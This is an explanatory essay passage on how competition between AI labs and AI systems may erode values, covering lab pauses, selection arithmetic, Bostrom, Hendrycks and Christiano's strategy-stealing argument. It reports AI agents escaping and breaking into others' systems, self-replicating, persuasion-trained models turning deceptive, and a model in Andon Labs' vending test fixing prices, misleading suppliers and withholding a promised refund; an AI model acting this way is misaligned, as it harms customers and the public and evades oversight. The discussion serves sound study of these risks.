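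OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence against value erosion than they first appear, because they followed break-ins and escapes. A developer whose agents attack other companies can lose customers and face lawsuits, so some of this caution also helps it compete. Anthropic's delay is better evidence because Amodei denied that any incident had prompted it. However, that denial is the company's own account.

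Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a company's restraint is real. 刘 (2026) reported in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai, that some people online suspected that OpenAI's August pause was marketing, or that safety might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The article confirms neither suspicion, but a company that wanted to look careful or hide a failure could announce much the same pause.

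### Did rivals gain from the pauses?

The public figures don't show whether OpenAI's August pause helped its rivals. Anthropic was already ahead in revenue before the pause, taking in more than $11.5 billion from April to June while OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, so the pause can't have caused its lead. Altman expected OpenAI to keep releasing models in the near term and thought the pause would affect later releases, so sales in the following weeks would reveal little. Both companies also slowed down that autumn, which makes it harder to compare a firm that paused with one that didn't. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies but doesn't measure what Meta gained.

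Restraint may also spread between firms, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a careful practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it, and Anthropic asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that those firms then become much more interested in the practice. If so, competition for staff rewards safety, just as competition for customers rewards safer cars. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He has firsthand knowledge of both, but he also has an obvious interest in being believed.

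One recent case fits this account loosely. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, but models from both companies had recently broken into other people's systems, which could explain both decisions.

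*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, sets two lists about Anthropic's conduct side by side. Amodei's list covers costly choices, such as delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The critics' list, compiled by Nathan Calvin, includes deals for 500 billion dollars' worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the revised safety policy, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Both lists can be accurate, because a company that believes it must lead in order to do good may sacrifice a great deal for safety but is unlikely to sacrifice its lead.

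Two companies over about three years are a small and unusual sample, since both present safety as central to their mission. Tracking weakened promises also misses firms that never published any, some of which may have been careless from the start. Safety also has powerful defenders. Governments, customers and a company's own researchers notice when an AI attacks someone's computers. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown after the summer's incidents. Staff leisure or users' privacy could erode without an incident that alarms so many people.

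### Models trained to win an audience

Researchers can put AI models under competitive pressure and measure how their behavior changes. *Moloch's Bargain* (Batu El and James Zou, 2025), whose title refers to the god in Scott Alexander's essay, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Rival versions wrote about the same product, candidate or news story, and another language model, playing various members of the public, chose between their messages. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained the models on the audience's reasons for its choices.

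The training worked, and the models also became less honest. The paper highlights these results:

| Task | Gain for the trained model | What else increased |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behavior, by 16.3% |

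The increases in the last column are relative to the untrained model. If 2 posts in 100 had contained disinformation before, a rise of 188.6 percent would bring the number to nearly 6. The models misled their audience even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The training rewarded whatever persuaded the audience, and false claims were sometimes persuasive.

The experiment selected behavior by its results, without any malicious operator. It also bears on the objection that competition protects customers who can recognize what is good for them, because the audience rewarded messages whose truth it could not check. A real buyer can return a product that doesn't match its description and warn other people, so the experiment probably overstates the reward for lying about a cheap product that people buy every week. Voters and social media users rarely find out so clearly that they were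 misled.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of competition from the effect of training a model to persuade. A company with no rivals might train a model on the same audience to sell as much as possible, and the model might learn the same tricks. If so, competition matters mainly because it gives companies a stronger reason to train models this way and puts those that refuse at a disadvantage.

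### Agents that share a resource or a market

Other experiments put models, without further training, in situations where individual and collective interests conflict. In 2024, a simulation called GovSim gave groups of AI agents a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, and most models used it up. Later experiments tested whether better reasoning would help, and some found that it made things worse.

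Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave each player 100 points to keep or put into a common pot, which was doubled and divided equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of the resulting 200, so each does best by keeping its points. But if all four contributed, each would end up with 200. An OpenAI model that answered directly contributed 96 percent of the time, while one that reasoned at length before answering contributed 20 percent of the time. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

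In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had models play a similar game over many rounds and choose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Some ordinary models built up and maintained high levels of cooperation. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models struggled to cooperate even though they had the means to enforce it.

These results fit the earlier point that a faithful adviser won't end a race. A model that analyzes a social dilemma more carefully can find the selfish answer more reliably. But the models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and other models could choose differently. Developers could train models to look for agreements, and a model with a human operator would be spending someone else's money, which might make it more or less selfish.

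A test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, came closer to a real market. In February 2026, the company published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran a simulated vending machine business and was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. In the version with competitors, the model persuaded its rivals to fix prices with it and sold supplies at a high markup to one that had run out of stock.

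The agents solved their coordination problem by fixing prices, but their customers would have paid more as a result. AI systems that reliably strike bargains could still harm everyone outside the bargain. When the same model ran its business without competitors, it also misled suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid, so competition can't explain all of its conduct. The instruction to do whatever it took to make money is an obvious alternative explanation.

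### The "Intelligence Rising" games

Unlike these experiments, the role-playing game "Intelligence Rising" includes governments, whose rivalry Dafoe considers the greatest obstacle to managing competition. Its players act as the leaders of states and AI companies, decide how to invest in new capabilities, and negotiate with each other as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024.

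Races often destabilized the simulated world, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Players reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal. If rivals can steal a model, the firm that built it gains less from its lead, and that firm's caution protects nobody once a less careful team has the same system. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

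The paper presents the games as a source of insight rather than a measurement, and its findings rest on what the facilitators noticed and remembered. The designers also decided in advance which technologies were possible and how dangerous they would be, so frequent disasters in the game may reflect the rules more than the players. Players don't lose their jobs or their country if a gamble fails, which may make them bolder than real leaders, while people who volunteer for an exercise about AI risk may be more inclined to cooperate. Role-play can be good at uncovering moves that a simple model leaves out. A two-player payoff table, for example, can't represent a company that resists its own government, or a treaty that collapses because nobody can tell whether the other side has kept it.

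## How selection favors those who care only about growth

The races described so far change only how the competitors behave. Over longer periods, competition can also change who the competitors are. If groups with certain values grow faster than others, more of the world's wealth comes to serve those values, even if nobody changes their mind or breaks a promise.

### The arithmetic of selection

Selection requires that agents (people, families, companies, states or AI systems) differ in what they value, that those differences affect how fast they grow, and that their successors inherit their values.

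Suppose that wealth earns 3 percent a year and that two groups own all of it. The savers reinvest everything and grow by 3 percent a year. The spenders use 1 percent of their wealth each year for music, holidays and the care of the old, so they grow by 2 percent. A group that starts with wealth W and grows at a rate g has W × e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. Dividing the savers' wealth by the spenders' gives

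ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^((g₁ − g₂)t),

where g₁ is the savers' growth rate and g₂ the spenders'. Only the gap between the two rates matters. If the savers start with 1 percent of all wealth, the starting ratio is 1 to 99, and they own half of everything when e^(0.01t) reaches 99. That takes about 460 years. If the gap were ten percentage points, it would take about 46.

| Savers' share, starting from 1% | Gap of one point | Gap of ten points |
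|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 460 years | 46 years |
| 90% | 680 years | 68 years |
| 99% | 920 years | 92 years |

The change is easy to miss at first. With a gap of one percentage point, the savers still own less than 3 percent of all wealth after a century. Even if they began with only a millionth, they would reach half in about 1,380 years, only three times as long as before.

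As in the forum scenario, the spenders lose only in relative terms. By the time the savers own half of everything, the spenders are about 9,800 times as rich as they were at the start.

Imperfect inheritance weakens selection. Suppose that every year half a percent of the savers' wealth passes to heirs who would rather spend it, and that no wealth moves the other way. The savers' share of total wealth then levels off at one half. If 1 percent or more of their wealth passes to spenders each year, their share never grows. Selection also requires the gap in growth to last, and the spenders could close it by saving now and enjoying their wealth later, if nothing about their values prevents this.

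### Bostrom's two futures

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), which considers where selection might lead, argues against assuming that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so in the past. Past progress may have been luck, and our existence is poor evidence that it wasn't. Even if life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, anyone able to consider the question would live on one of the others and look back on a long record of success.

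One of Bostrom's two scenarios starts with *uploads*, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, made from detailed scans. Later, engineers learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs to do its accounts can then rent an arithmetic module, and it can rent others for language and even for running its own life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient, so the others outcompete them. Eventually, complete minds may disappear and leave only modules that trade with one another.

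Bostrom calls such a society, in a sense, "uninhabited". It could be richer and more intricate than ours and still contain nobody whose welfare matters. People usually value a company or a state only for what it does for its members, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain doesn't wrong that part. The loss in this scenario is that none of the machines are conscious. Bostrom doesn't object to minds made of silicon.

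In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. Humor, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Future conditions might instead reward "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

Neither scenario needs a disobedient AI. Each rented module does what its customer asks, and each customer has a good reason to rent it.

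The module scenario depends on an engineering guess. An arithmetic module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case whole minds of roughly human size could remain the most efficient unit. Bostrom allows for this but sees no good reason to be confident of it, since the human brain evolved under limits, such as slow connections between separate brains, that wouldn't apply to digital minds. He predicts neither future but argues that nobody has strong grounds to rule them out.

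### Minds that anyone can copy

Leisure and incomes have grown together for two centuries, which seems to contradict this argument. Bostrom answers that humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that our desires no longer fit the conditions we live in. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. People evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which produced plenty of offspring before contraception existed, but no strong desire for offspring as such.

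Bostrom expects this would change if technology stood still. People with a stronger wish for children, or an aversion to birth control, would leave more descendants, and a culture that favored large families could spread faster than any gene. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that opposed birth control. In a 1950s study, Hutterite women had nine children on average.

Biology also slows population growth, since a couple can have about one child a year and the child takes some fifteen years to mature. An upload or an AI could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. Suppose the economy doubles every year while the number of copies doubles every month. After a year, total income has doubled but 4,096 times as many minds share it, so average income has fallen to about 1/2,000 of what it was.

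If a digital worker earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, anyone willing to make another copy gains $49 for every hour it works. The new copies compete for the same jobs and push the wage down until it barely covers the $1, leaving little reason to make more. The economist Thomas Malthus similarly feared that higher wages for human workers would lead to more surviving children and so to lower wages. Digital copying would remove the delays that kept his fear from coming true. Restraint by most people wouldn't help, because a few willing copiers could fill the whole labor market. A government that allowed unlimited copying couldn't guarantee every copy a decent income either, because the program would soon go bankrupt.

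However, people who own land, companies or computers don't live on wages, and cheap labor could make them very rich. The argument implies poverty for those who have only their work to sell. It implies an overall loss of value only if the owners don't use their gains for anything good, or if the workers' lives are bad.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes such an economy in detail. Its "ems", short for emulations, are mostly copies of a small number of exceptionally productive people, and they work for most of their waking hours. Hanson judges this world more favorably than Bostrom does a world of drudgery. An em at subsistence has to pay for its computing, but it doesn't go hungry or fall ill, and it can live in pleasant virtual surroundings. Ems still fall in love, joke and take pride in their work. If most of their lives are worth living, their enormous number counts heavily in the world's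 favor.

This disagreement is partly about morality, over whether a vast number of hard-working lives can make up for lost leisure, and partly about engineering. Hanson's ems stay human because their makers can copy a brain but don't understand it well enough to redesign it, whereas Bostrom's outsourcing begins once engineers can take minds apart. Hanson's world could therefore be a stage on the way to Bostrom's.

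### Would art and play survive as display?

People dance, write poems and throw parties although none of this feeds them, and their ancestors did similar things under much harsher selection. Biologists explain many such habits as costly signals. Only a healthy peacock can sustain a huge tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health. Digital minds might need to prove their quality too, and if they did so through music or wit, competition would preserve some of what we value.

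Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and beings that copy themselves don't need mates. Better evidence may also replace display, just as a bank today checks a borrower's accounts and ignores their expensive watch. An auditor who could inspect a digital mind directly would make most showing off pointless. Costly signals can also be worthless in themselves, as when rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth in public at potlatch ceremonies. Future signals might be beautiful, but Bostrom thinks they could just as well be ugly.

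### Losing everything or losing a share

Bostrom uses *eudaemonic agents* for those who keep consciousness and activities that are worthwhile in themselves. Competition could drive them to extinction, or leave them alive and even numerous while their share of the world's wealth kept falling.

The share equation supports only the conclusion that eudaemonic agents' share would fall. Their extinction would require something more, such as theft. Bostrom doubts that property rights would protect them forever, because much stronger neighbors could take their wealth by force or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Even open war might not eliminate them, because eudaemonic agents would probably belong to several of the competing alliances. Advanced minds might also be able to prove that they will always stay loyal to an alliance, in which case the eudaemonic agents who happened to join the winning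 side could be safe for good.

Bostrom still considers a shrinking share a disaster, because the others use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who mainly wants their own community to flourish may disagree. The spenders in the earlier example could be content with 9,800 times their original wealth. How bad the loss is depends on whether a good future gets better in proportion to its size.

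The damage may also come much sooner than the equation implies. A state that expects more single-minded rivals to overtake it in a century has reason to cut back on leisure and the arts now. Bostrom points out that such anticipation could immediately cause changes that selection alone would take ages to produce. Anthropic's loosened safety promise may be an early example. A state that stayed generous would merely lose ground to the others, so Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could steer the process.

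### Will selection shape AI systems?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will act on AI systems and that people should expect the winners to be selfish. AI systems meet the three conditions for selection because they differ from one another, developers build new systems out of old ones, and some systems spread more widely than others. Their generations can also be extremely short. Hendrycks calls a system "selfish" if it spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For instance, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

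In one example, responsible companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction has more options, so it tends to earn more and its use spreads. As in the example of the honest AI that loses contracts to a dishonest one, better alignment techniques wouldn't help, because competition selects among the instructions that operators give their AIs.

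Hendrycks also doubts that the forces behind cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals help their relatives, and they help partners who can return the favor. People aren't relatives of AIs, and people will have little to offer in return once AIs far surpass them at everything.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that the three conditions are too weak to support this prediction. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. People similarly decide which AI models to develop, release and discard, and they have reasons to discard the aggressive ones. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival systems, whereas evolution in the wild mostly works through small, blind variations within separate family lines. Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs would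 become very dangerous if they "went feral", that is, if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving in the full Darwinian sense. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does, and warn that current trends could soon lead to full Darwinian evolution. They object to comparing AI with livestock because people control animals by being more intelligent, and farmers never bred animals for ever greater intelligence. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. He adds that many breeders with different tastes should produce variety, as they did with dogs, rather than a single selfish type.

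Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even careful breeding can fail, because breeders can judge very complex systems only by their behavior, and no behavioral test can rule out a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. OpenAI's escaped agents are a better comparison here than chess programs, which can't plan an escape because they know only the board. But escaped systems evolve only if they reproduce, vary and compete, and Boudry expects defenders to keep them in check, as they have done with computer viruses for decades.

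This dispute matters less for value erosion than for AI takeover. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could breed AIs for lethality and still fully control them. Boudry also compares breeding AI to hold users' attention with designing cigarettes to be addictive, and he blames the harm on human motives, not on blind evolution. That is a fair point against Hendrycks, but the breeders compete too. If the companies and armies that breed the most ruthless AIs grow faster, ruthless AIs will become common even if they all remain obedient.

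Small digital worlds offer some evidence of what happens when nobody selects on purpose. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, where short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* reports that the only pressure was to copy quickly, and that the programs became shorter and shorter. Some dropped their own copying instructions and ran those of their neighbors. This looks a little like Bostrom's outsourcing, because the programs gave up an ability that took fewer resources to get from others.

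Evolution didn't stop with these stripped-down parasites, however. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how they were followed by parasites of parasites, defenses against them, and eventually programs that cooperated. Which programs win also depends on their environment. In Avida, a later system of the same kind, the fastest copier takes over under simple conditions, but *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* explains that experimenters can also create environments in which a program must be able to process a particular nutrient. None of these programs has a mind, so they can't show whether selection would remove consciousness as it removed the copying instructions.

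### Perfect copies and unequal growth

Digital technology could make inheritance almost perfect. Cells miscopy about one DNA letter in 100,000 before repair, and the errors that survive repair supply some of the variation that evolution works on. A computer can be far more accurate by keeping several copies of a file and using the majority value at each position. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about three in a trillion, and more copies reduce it further.

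Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed descriptions of many kinds of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This gives technical support to an idea that previously had little. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of its author's case for the importance of this century and calls his earlier treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

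Storing a description of some values is easier than keeping an agent faithful to them. Bostrom expects that advanced beings could prevent random copying errors but would struggle to foresee how their values might shift as they learned, gained new abilities or combined parts of different minds. A society could prevent such shifts by banning all experimentation and growth, but Bostrom finds that unattractive in itself.

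Even perfect copying of values does not change the share equation. The savers and spenders in the first calculation already pass on their values without error, and the savers still take over. Perfect copying makes matters worse for the spenders, because it removes the drift among the savers' heirs that would have limited the savers to half of all wealth. Preserved values keep their influence only if something also stops more competitive groups from outgrowing them. An institution with enough power over its rivals could do this.

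One essay on an online forum gives a probability of at least 30 percent that agents' values will always affect how well they compete. The strategy-stealing assumption suggests that agents with different values could compete equally well by copying the winners' strategy, but an agent that does this still has to make sure that each improved version of itself shares its goals. An agent that is happy for almost any successor to have power can skip these checks, redesign itself more boldly and grow faster. Competition would then favor agents that are only moderately attached to their present values.

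Even if the checks slowed growth by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, careful agents who started with half of all wealth would be down to 1 percent in about 4,600 years. That is a short time compared with the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind. But resources are limited, so growth can't continue at such rates for millions of years. Once every resource has an owner who can defend it, growing slowly no longer shrinks careful agents' share. The essay's argument is strongest while there is still something new to claim or invent.

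"Value Erosion" argues that an AI that must carry human values unchanged through thousands of redesigns is at a disadvantage. So is a fanatical paperclip-maker, because it must also preserve its goal through each redesign. The essay therefore predicts a future that resembles the rise of an unknown alien species and, as a guess, puts its value at about a tenth of that of a future in which people stay in control.

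### How bad would the winners' world be?

Carlsmith thinks a world of power-maximizers would be more than a universe full of mindless dust. To spread among the stars and defeat clever rivals, power-maximizers would have to build spaceships, solve unfamiliar problems and keep learning. How good such a world would be therefore depends largely on which of the things we value come with intelligence or help in gaining power.

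Consciousness might survive the competition. If any mind that models the world and itself has experiences, a world of power-maximizers would be full of experience. If consciousness is instead peculiar to how animal brains work, competition could eliminate it as a waste of resources. Nobody knows which is true, and Carlsmith leaves the question open. Even a conscious world might contain a great deal of suffering. Pleasure could survive if it comes from getting what one wants, but Carlsmith is less hopeful about that.

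Curiosity is more likely to survive, since an agent that stops learning will meet problems it can't solve, but competition would reward curiosity only as far as it is useful. Cooperation is useful too, and even the programs in Tierra, which had no minds, came to cooperate. But competition favors cooperating with those who can help or do harm, which gives no reason to be kind to the weak. Carlsmith points to missiles, which aren't especially beautiful, in reply to people who hope that whatever works well will also be beautiful, as a gazelle is.

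Others are more hopeful. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, a talk at a workshop on life after AGI, Beren (2026) asked how human values might survive among many competing AIs. An organizer of the workshop credited the speaker with observing that many animals share a good number of our values. If care for the young or a liking for play evolved many times, these values may be less accidental than they seem. But animals, like us, have bodies, parents and short lives, which digital minds need not have. In another talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organization, argued that competition between states can settle into a pattern that preserves citizens' welfare, for example when there are only two states. This may not happen when there are many competitors.

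Variety could be another advantage. Power-maximizers might all converge on one best design and repeat it everywhere, but they might also keep changing to outdo one another, as species do in a rainforest. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about wild nature, which some love and others find full of misery. He still thinks people shouldn't simply let unlimited competition run, because it could plausibly turn out very badly.

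## Whether agents with good values can copy the winners

The savers in the earlier example overtook the spenders only because the spenders spent 1 percent of their wealth every year. Someone who wants a future full of music and holidays could instead reinvest everything, defend their fortune as fiercely as any rival would, and pay for these at the end. If agents with good values can do this, competition selects against early spending but not against good values.

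Owners can end up with much more if they wait to spend. A fortune of 100 units that earns 3 percent a year grows to about 2,009 in a century if its owner spends nothing. An owner who spends 1 percent of it each year will have spent about 320 units by then and have 739 left. The patient owner has nearly twice as much as those two amounts combined, and exactly as much as a power-maximizer who started with the same fortune.

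### The argument from patience

Christiano (2013) used this reasoning in *Why might the future be good?* against the common expectation that evolution will eventually eliminate altruism. Like the earlier agents that wanted happy people and paperclips, an altruist will gather resources first instead of letting a rival expand unchecked. Carl Shulman has made a similar argument about settling space.

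Animals and organizations that simply have a drive to expand have usually done well, which seems to be evidence that agents with good values can't copy them. Christiano's explanation is that animals don't plan backward from distant goals, so evolution could make them grow only by giving them drives that lead directly to growth. People also pass on their values badly. Children differ from their parents, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the values of the people it can hire. AI could remove both limits, because its designers could build agents that expand as a means to an end and give their successors exactly the same end.

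Selection favors patience among such agents, as it favored the savers. The same holds in politics, where people who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their influence to shape it then instead of to win victories today. Christiano argued that the most influential values in a thousand years will be those of people who cared what would happen then.

But a paperclip-maker can be patient too, so the argument gives grounds for hope only if people's wishes for the distant future are mostly good. Christiano thought they were, because selfish wishes mostly concern a person's own lifetime. He guessed that a successful bargain over everyone's long-term wishes would fall short of his own ideal by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. He admitted he was generalizing mainly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply to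 his essay, adds that even if people with our values gain outsized influence, it is unclear whether they will make the future go well.

Deciding when to stop saving is also difficult. If a power-maximizer is still growing when the altruist starts to spend, the altruist falls behind just as the spenders did. Saving first and spending later works if growth eventually ends for everyone and the altruist's property is secure by then. Otherwise, the altruist can keep its share only by never spending it.

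### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019) generalized the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose that AI systems with bad goals control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of *flexible influence*. Flexible influence means resources and power that they can later use however they choose. It has to be flexible because people, unlike a paperclip-maker, don't yet know what they want in the long run.

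The people divide into 99 groups, each with 1 percent of the resources, and the AI has the remaining 1 percent. If every group is as effective as the AI, each of the 100 parties can expect 1 percent of the future, so people together can expect to keep 99 percent. The same reasoning applies if the rival is a perfectly obedient AI whose owner wants only power.

The name comes from the mathematics of games. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, which never does harm, and then follow that strategy. The argument doesn't require the first player to watch the opponent and copy the moves. Christiano likewise expects a friendly AI to find the strategy for itself, by whatever method its rival used, rather than by spying, which would be useless against a rival that strikes first.

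The arithmetic rests on a theorem by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. The theorem applies to games that are unit-sum, meaning the players' shares always add up to 1, and symmetric, meaning players who exchange actions also exchange shares. Suppose that a coalition contains a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and its rivals make up the rest. The coalition splits into k − 1 teams as large as the rival team, and each team chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the rivals do. By symmetry, all k teams can expect the same share, 1/k, so the coalition can expect (k − 1)/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's 99 percent.

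The theorem's guarantee holds only for majorities, so it doesn't apply if good values start out with 1 percent of the world's resources. In a game where the prize goes to everyone who names the most popular of 1,000 words, a majority that secretly agrees on a word will take nearly everything, and the minority can't stop it. A majority can also copy a minority's habit of favoring its own allies, but a minority gains much less by copying the majority.

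Even a majority can copy its rivals' strategy only if it knows what the strategy is, and the strategy has to work as well from the majority's position as from theirs. Taylor left open how to translate a plan from one agent's circumstances to another's. This looks easy for many plans. For example, an AI can follow a rival's investment strategy and have the money paid into a different account.

Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to serve as a starting point, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Some readers took the same list as proof that the assumption is mostly false. Christiano considers the most important failure to be that people might not manage to align AI at all. Most of the others would remain even if AI were aligned. For example, an agent willing to threaten everyone with destruction has a bargaining tool that its victims can't copy.

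### Goals that are easier to serve

Organizations may pursue some goals more effectively than others. A large organization can check whether it has met a sales target far more easily than whether it has made its customers' lives better. If organizations with measurable goals work better, those goals will gain influence whether or not anyone cares about them. Christiano takes this seriously but thinks that institutions are still much weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees is powerful mainly because staff and shareholders support it, and most of its power goes into paying them. Goals that are hard to measure could also have an advantage in some cases, since a cause that people believe in can attract able staff for less than a bank would have to pay them.

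Simple goals may also make it easier to cooperate. Two AIs with explicit goals could write down an exact compromise and pursue it together, while people who are still working out what they want would have to agree on how to govern whatever they jointly produced. AIs with 1 percent of the resources might then form one very efficient coalition, while the people holding the rest might fail to form 99 others like it. To get around this, Christiano suggests that ten groups with 1 percent each could hold a lottery for control of the combined 10 percent, which leaves each group's expected share unchanged, or they could divide the proceeds equally and decide later how to use them. These arrangements work best among people who trust each other, which gives decent agents an advantage. Power-maximizers who each want power for themselves have no shared goal to pursue together.

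Some values could also be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Christiano imagines a world where more people can be won over by a slogan such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" than by a subtle set of human values. People with subtle values would then lose followers and be unable to copy their rivals' campaign. He credits Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI risk, with stressing this danger. It isn't obvious that bad values are easier to spread, though, since kindness has wide appeal and few people would be drawn to growth for its own sake.

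Value drift between generations has been the most obvious failure so far. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future could not reliably make later generations carry them out, while one who trusted posterity only had to make sure that civilization survived. Christiano worries about this roughly a tenth as much as about other kinds of drift. He argues that our own values exist because earlier generations gave way, and that we should do the same for the next. He worries more about changes that technology might bring, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

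Machines could make the handover between generations optional, but the effort of guarding against drift would then put agents at a disadvantage, as in the earlier example of agents who check each improved version of themselves. Carlsmith includes this disadvantage in his list of failures. It affects anyone who is particular about their successors, whether their values are good or bad. People who hope to keep learning may be affected most, because they have to tell growth from corruption, whereas a paperclip-maker can treat every change in its goal as an error.

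### What people want besides influence

People also care about the present. Christiano supposes that an AI with 1 percent of resources spends all of them on influencing the future, while the people with the other 99 percent spend only a tenth of theirs. The people then spend 9.9 percent of total resources on the future and the AI spends 1 percent, so the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent.

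Christiano considers this a one-time loss, which seems to conflict with the example of the savers and spenders, whose shares diverged indefinitely. But the loss compounds only if people keep spending from the money they set aside. If they put a tenth of their wealth into a fund that never spends anything, the fund starts out small but then grows as fast as the AI's wealth. He adds that a majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

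People also want to stay alive, which their enemies can exploit. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. An AI whose goal is "whatever this person wants" has a practical reason to keep the person alive, because it needs them in order to find out what that is. Machines also depend on vulnerable infrastructure, such as power stations and chip factories, and Christiano doesn't claim to know which side is more fragile.

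An attacker could also leave the person alive and change what they want. Isolation would be a good defense against manipulation, but most people wouldn't accept a life without open conversation, and a rival whose goal is stored in a computer file wouldn't have to make that sacrifice. In an emergency, people could put themselves in cold storage and let their AIs keep fighting. Christiano thinks this would work but almost certainly won't be necessary.

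### Means that good agents refuse

Carlsmith is more worried about methods that good agents won't use, such as lying, cheating and stealing. Even a small disadvantage adds up. Suppose an agent's scruples reduce its gains by 2 percent each year, so that its wealth grows by 2.94 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3. If it started with half of all wealth, it would hold only 1 percent after about 7,700 years. Scruples could also be an advantage, since honesty wins trust.

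Some strategies are harmful in themselves. If the fastest way to build an economy involves vast numbers of suffering digital workers, an agent with good values can't copy it without causing suffering that the agent wants to prevent. Wei Dai suggested that a hostile AI might even choose cruel methods so that agents with good values couldn't copy them. Christiano replied that it wasn't clear this was possible.

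The same worry applies to political systems. Free societies have competed well over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks that period covers only a small sample of possible systems, and some tyranny nobody has tried might do better.

Agents that think less about what they are doing may also have an advantage. Carlsmith imagines an agent that never stops to think about the great suffering its strategy causes, though a moment's thought would appall it. More careful rivals lose time and may miss the opportunity. But an agent that doesn't stop to think will also miss mistakes that hurt its own interests.

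Carlsmith admits that such examples are slightly unfair, because he gets to choose the rival. The assumption fails if any possible set of values has an advantage over good ones, but that does little harm unless someone actually holds those values. Many selfish or misguided agents have scruples, fragile bodies and children they love, so good agents can compete with them on equal terms. The power-maximizer is the hardest case because it has no other goals to slow it down.

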